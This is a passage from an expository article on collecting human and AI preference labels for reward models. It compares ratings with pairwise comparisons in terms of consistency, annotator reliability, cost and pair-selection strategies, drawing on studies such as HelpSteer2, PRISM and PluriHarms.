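| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result in only 40.6% of pairs, when chance would produce about 33%. But most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

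Much of the remaining conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, all using comparisons, and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side reported a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

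The HelpSteer2 data look much more consistent. The same annotators rated two answers and then compared them, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their preferences and the differences in their helpfulness ratings. But annotators who had just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 would be expected to prefer the first, and averaging and filtering removed much of the noise. The true consistency between the two formats probably lies between these results.

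AI judges have a similar problem. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 rated one answer higher but chose the other in a direct comparison for 8.9% of 42,000 pairs. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found outright reversals in 20.15% of the pairs in a training set of AI judgements about robot videos. Both figures are for machine labels, so neither directly replicates the experiment with people.

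Bansal and colleagues also tested whether an evaluation format favours models trained on the same format. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

| Gain in win rate over the unaided chatbot | People compared answers | People rated answers |
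|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead of the one trained on ratings when people compared answers, but the two were about level when people rated them. The 0.7-point lead for ratings is too small to be meaningful with 553 questions. An evaluation that uses only comparisons could therefore overstate the benefit of training on them.

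### Reward models on matched data

Wang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to directly compare regression with Bradley–Terry training. They trained each reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, order only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with added margins | 91.5% |
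| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then Bradley–Terry, order only | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

This result counts against the ordinal case, because RewardBench tests only order, yet the model trained on averaged ratings beat the one trained on order alone. Adding the strength of each preference closed most of the gap, so the extra information in ratings seems to have helped more than their distortions hurt. Finally, extrapolating from the regression model to the best combined model raised accuracy to 94.1%.

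The match wasn't perfect because the team removed pairs without a clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs, or about 14,000 of the roughly 21,000 rated answers. The ratings were also unusually clean, since the team had already discarded about half of them. With noisier ratings or fewer annotators per answer, training on order might do better. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to matter, and the lead of 1.5 points comes from one language model and one benchmark.

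Wang and colleagues report poor results from their early attempts to train Bradley–Terry models on pairs derived from the ratings. They suspect that people rating answers one at a time don't consider small differences they would notice in a comparison. Afsharrad and colleagues later experimented on HelpSteer2 and its successor and also found that strength of preference can help, but they compared ways of using graded comparisons and did not repeat the test against regression.

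### When people don't repeat their answers

When one person gives different answers to the same question, the label may not reflect a stable preference, whereas disagreement between people may reflect real differences of opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. "Slightly better" choices were much less stable than "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

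Repeated answers could match 68% of the time for two reasons. People might have a real but weak preference in every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A Bradley–Terry model can learn from every pair in the first case, but nearly two thirds of the labels are noise in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking about each pair several times, but asking twice isn't enough.

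Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels are of the second kind. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, they looked at 683 cases where someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

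Wording also affected judgements of harm. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a rephrased version 0.

These inconsistencies may not average out. More consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

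The two datasets contain scores, so they don't show that comparisons are equally unstable. Some of the changes could come from drift in how people used the scale, which a comparison would avoid. But a comparison can't give people a preference they don't have, and the result after three days suggests that comparisons are unstable too. The painting experts were more consistent, giving the same answer in 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated comparisons, though they had far more expertise and saw the repeats within the same phase of the work.

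### What the judgements cost

Comparing two items can be as quick as rating one. The painting experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair. But there were many more pairs than paintings, so the comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7.

One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced a ranking with an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. This favours the ratings because three experts make up more of the full panel than one does, but a project with a fixed budget could still do better by hiring more raters than by collecting comparisons from fewer experts.

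Han and colleagues cite a study in which best-worst choices took about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. Comparisons also cost more than ratings when the judge is an AI. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 but $600 for 46,500 comparisons, partly because they asked about each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first answer.

Both formats usually need several people per item. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured the reliability of one person's preference judgements at 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. If one person's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

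$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Asking four people raises reliability to 0.56 for text, and asking three raises it to 0.58 for audio, both of which are moderate. Good reliability would take about nine times as many judgements as asking one person.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Few projects can compare every pair, and the choice of pairs affects accuracy. Suppose annotators compare 50 items in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on. The estimated difference between the first and last items is then the sum of 49 noisy differences. If they instead compare every item with one reference item, the estimated difference between any two items combines at most two noisy differences.

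Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error grows as the square of the number of items when annotators compare all pairs or compare every item with one reference item. It grows at least as fast as the cube when they compare items in a chain, each with the next. In their crowdsourced experiments on circles, ages and distances, comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and using a chain the largest.

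To test how many pairs they could omit, the painting researchers had an AI model judge every pair. A ranking from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. This suggests that judging every pair is rarely worth the effort, though human judgements may be noisier.

*Adaptive selection* uses earlier results to choose the next pair. To place a new item among 50 ranked ones, an annotator can compare it with the middle item, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on. If the annotator makes no mistakes, six comparisons are enough, instead of 50. The procedure for Amazon reviews similarly reduces the number of comparisons by comparing reviews only within their own group after each round.

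Early mistakes matter more when workers make fewer comparisons. If a worker wrongly puts a glowing review in the bottom third, workers in later rounds compare it only with other reviews in that third and never correct the error. Repeating the early comparisons reduces this risk but adds back some of the work that the method avoids.

A simpler alternative is to compare each item with a few reference items. To label about 3,000 paintings, researchers had an AI model compare all pairs among 50 of them, then compare each remaining painting with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair. The same method could work with human judges if the reference items cover the full range of quality. Otherwise the best items would win almost every comparison, and the results wouldn't show how they rank against each other.

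### Which tasks suit which format

Comparisons are better than ratings when people can perceive a difference but struggle to put a number on it, as with circles and piano notes. They also suit fine distinctions between a few dozen items, such as paintings, if experts have the time and the project needs only a ranking.

Ratings are the better choice for large collections of items that differ clearly, such as product reviews rated for positivity. They are also necessary for deciding whether an item is good enough, unless annotators compare each item with a reference of known quality.

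For reward models, the HelpSteer2 results support collecting both ratings and graded comparisons when the annotators are careful and each answer gets several judgements. If the budget allows only comparisons, also asking annotators how strong each preference is costs little and can recover much of the information that order alone leaves out.

Before collecting labels on a contested or unfamiliar question, such as how harmful a request is, a developer should ask some people the same question twice. If their answers change, neither ratings nor comparisons will give dependable labels until the question is clearer.
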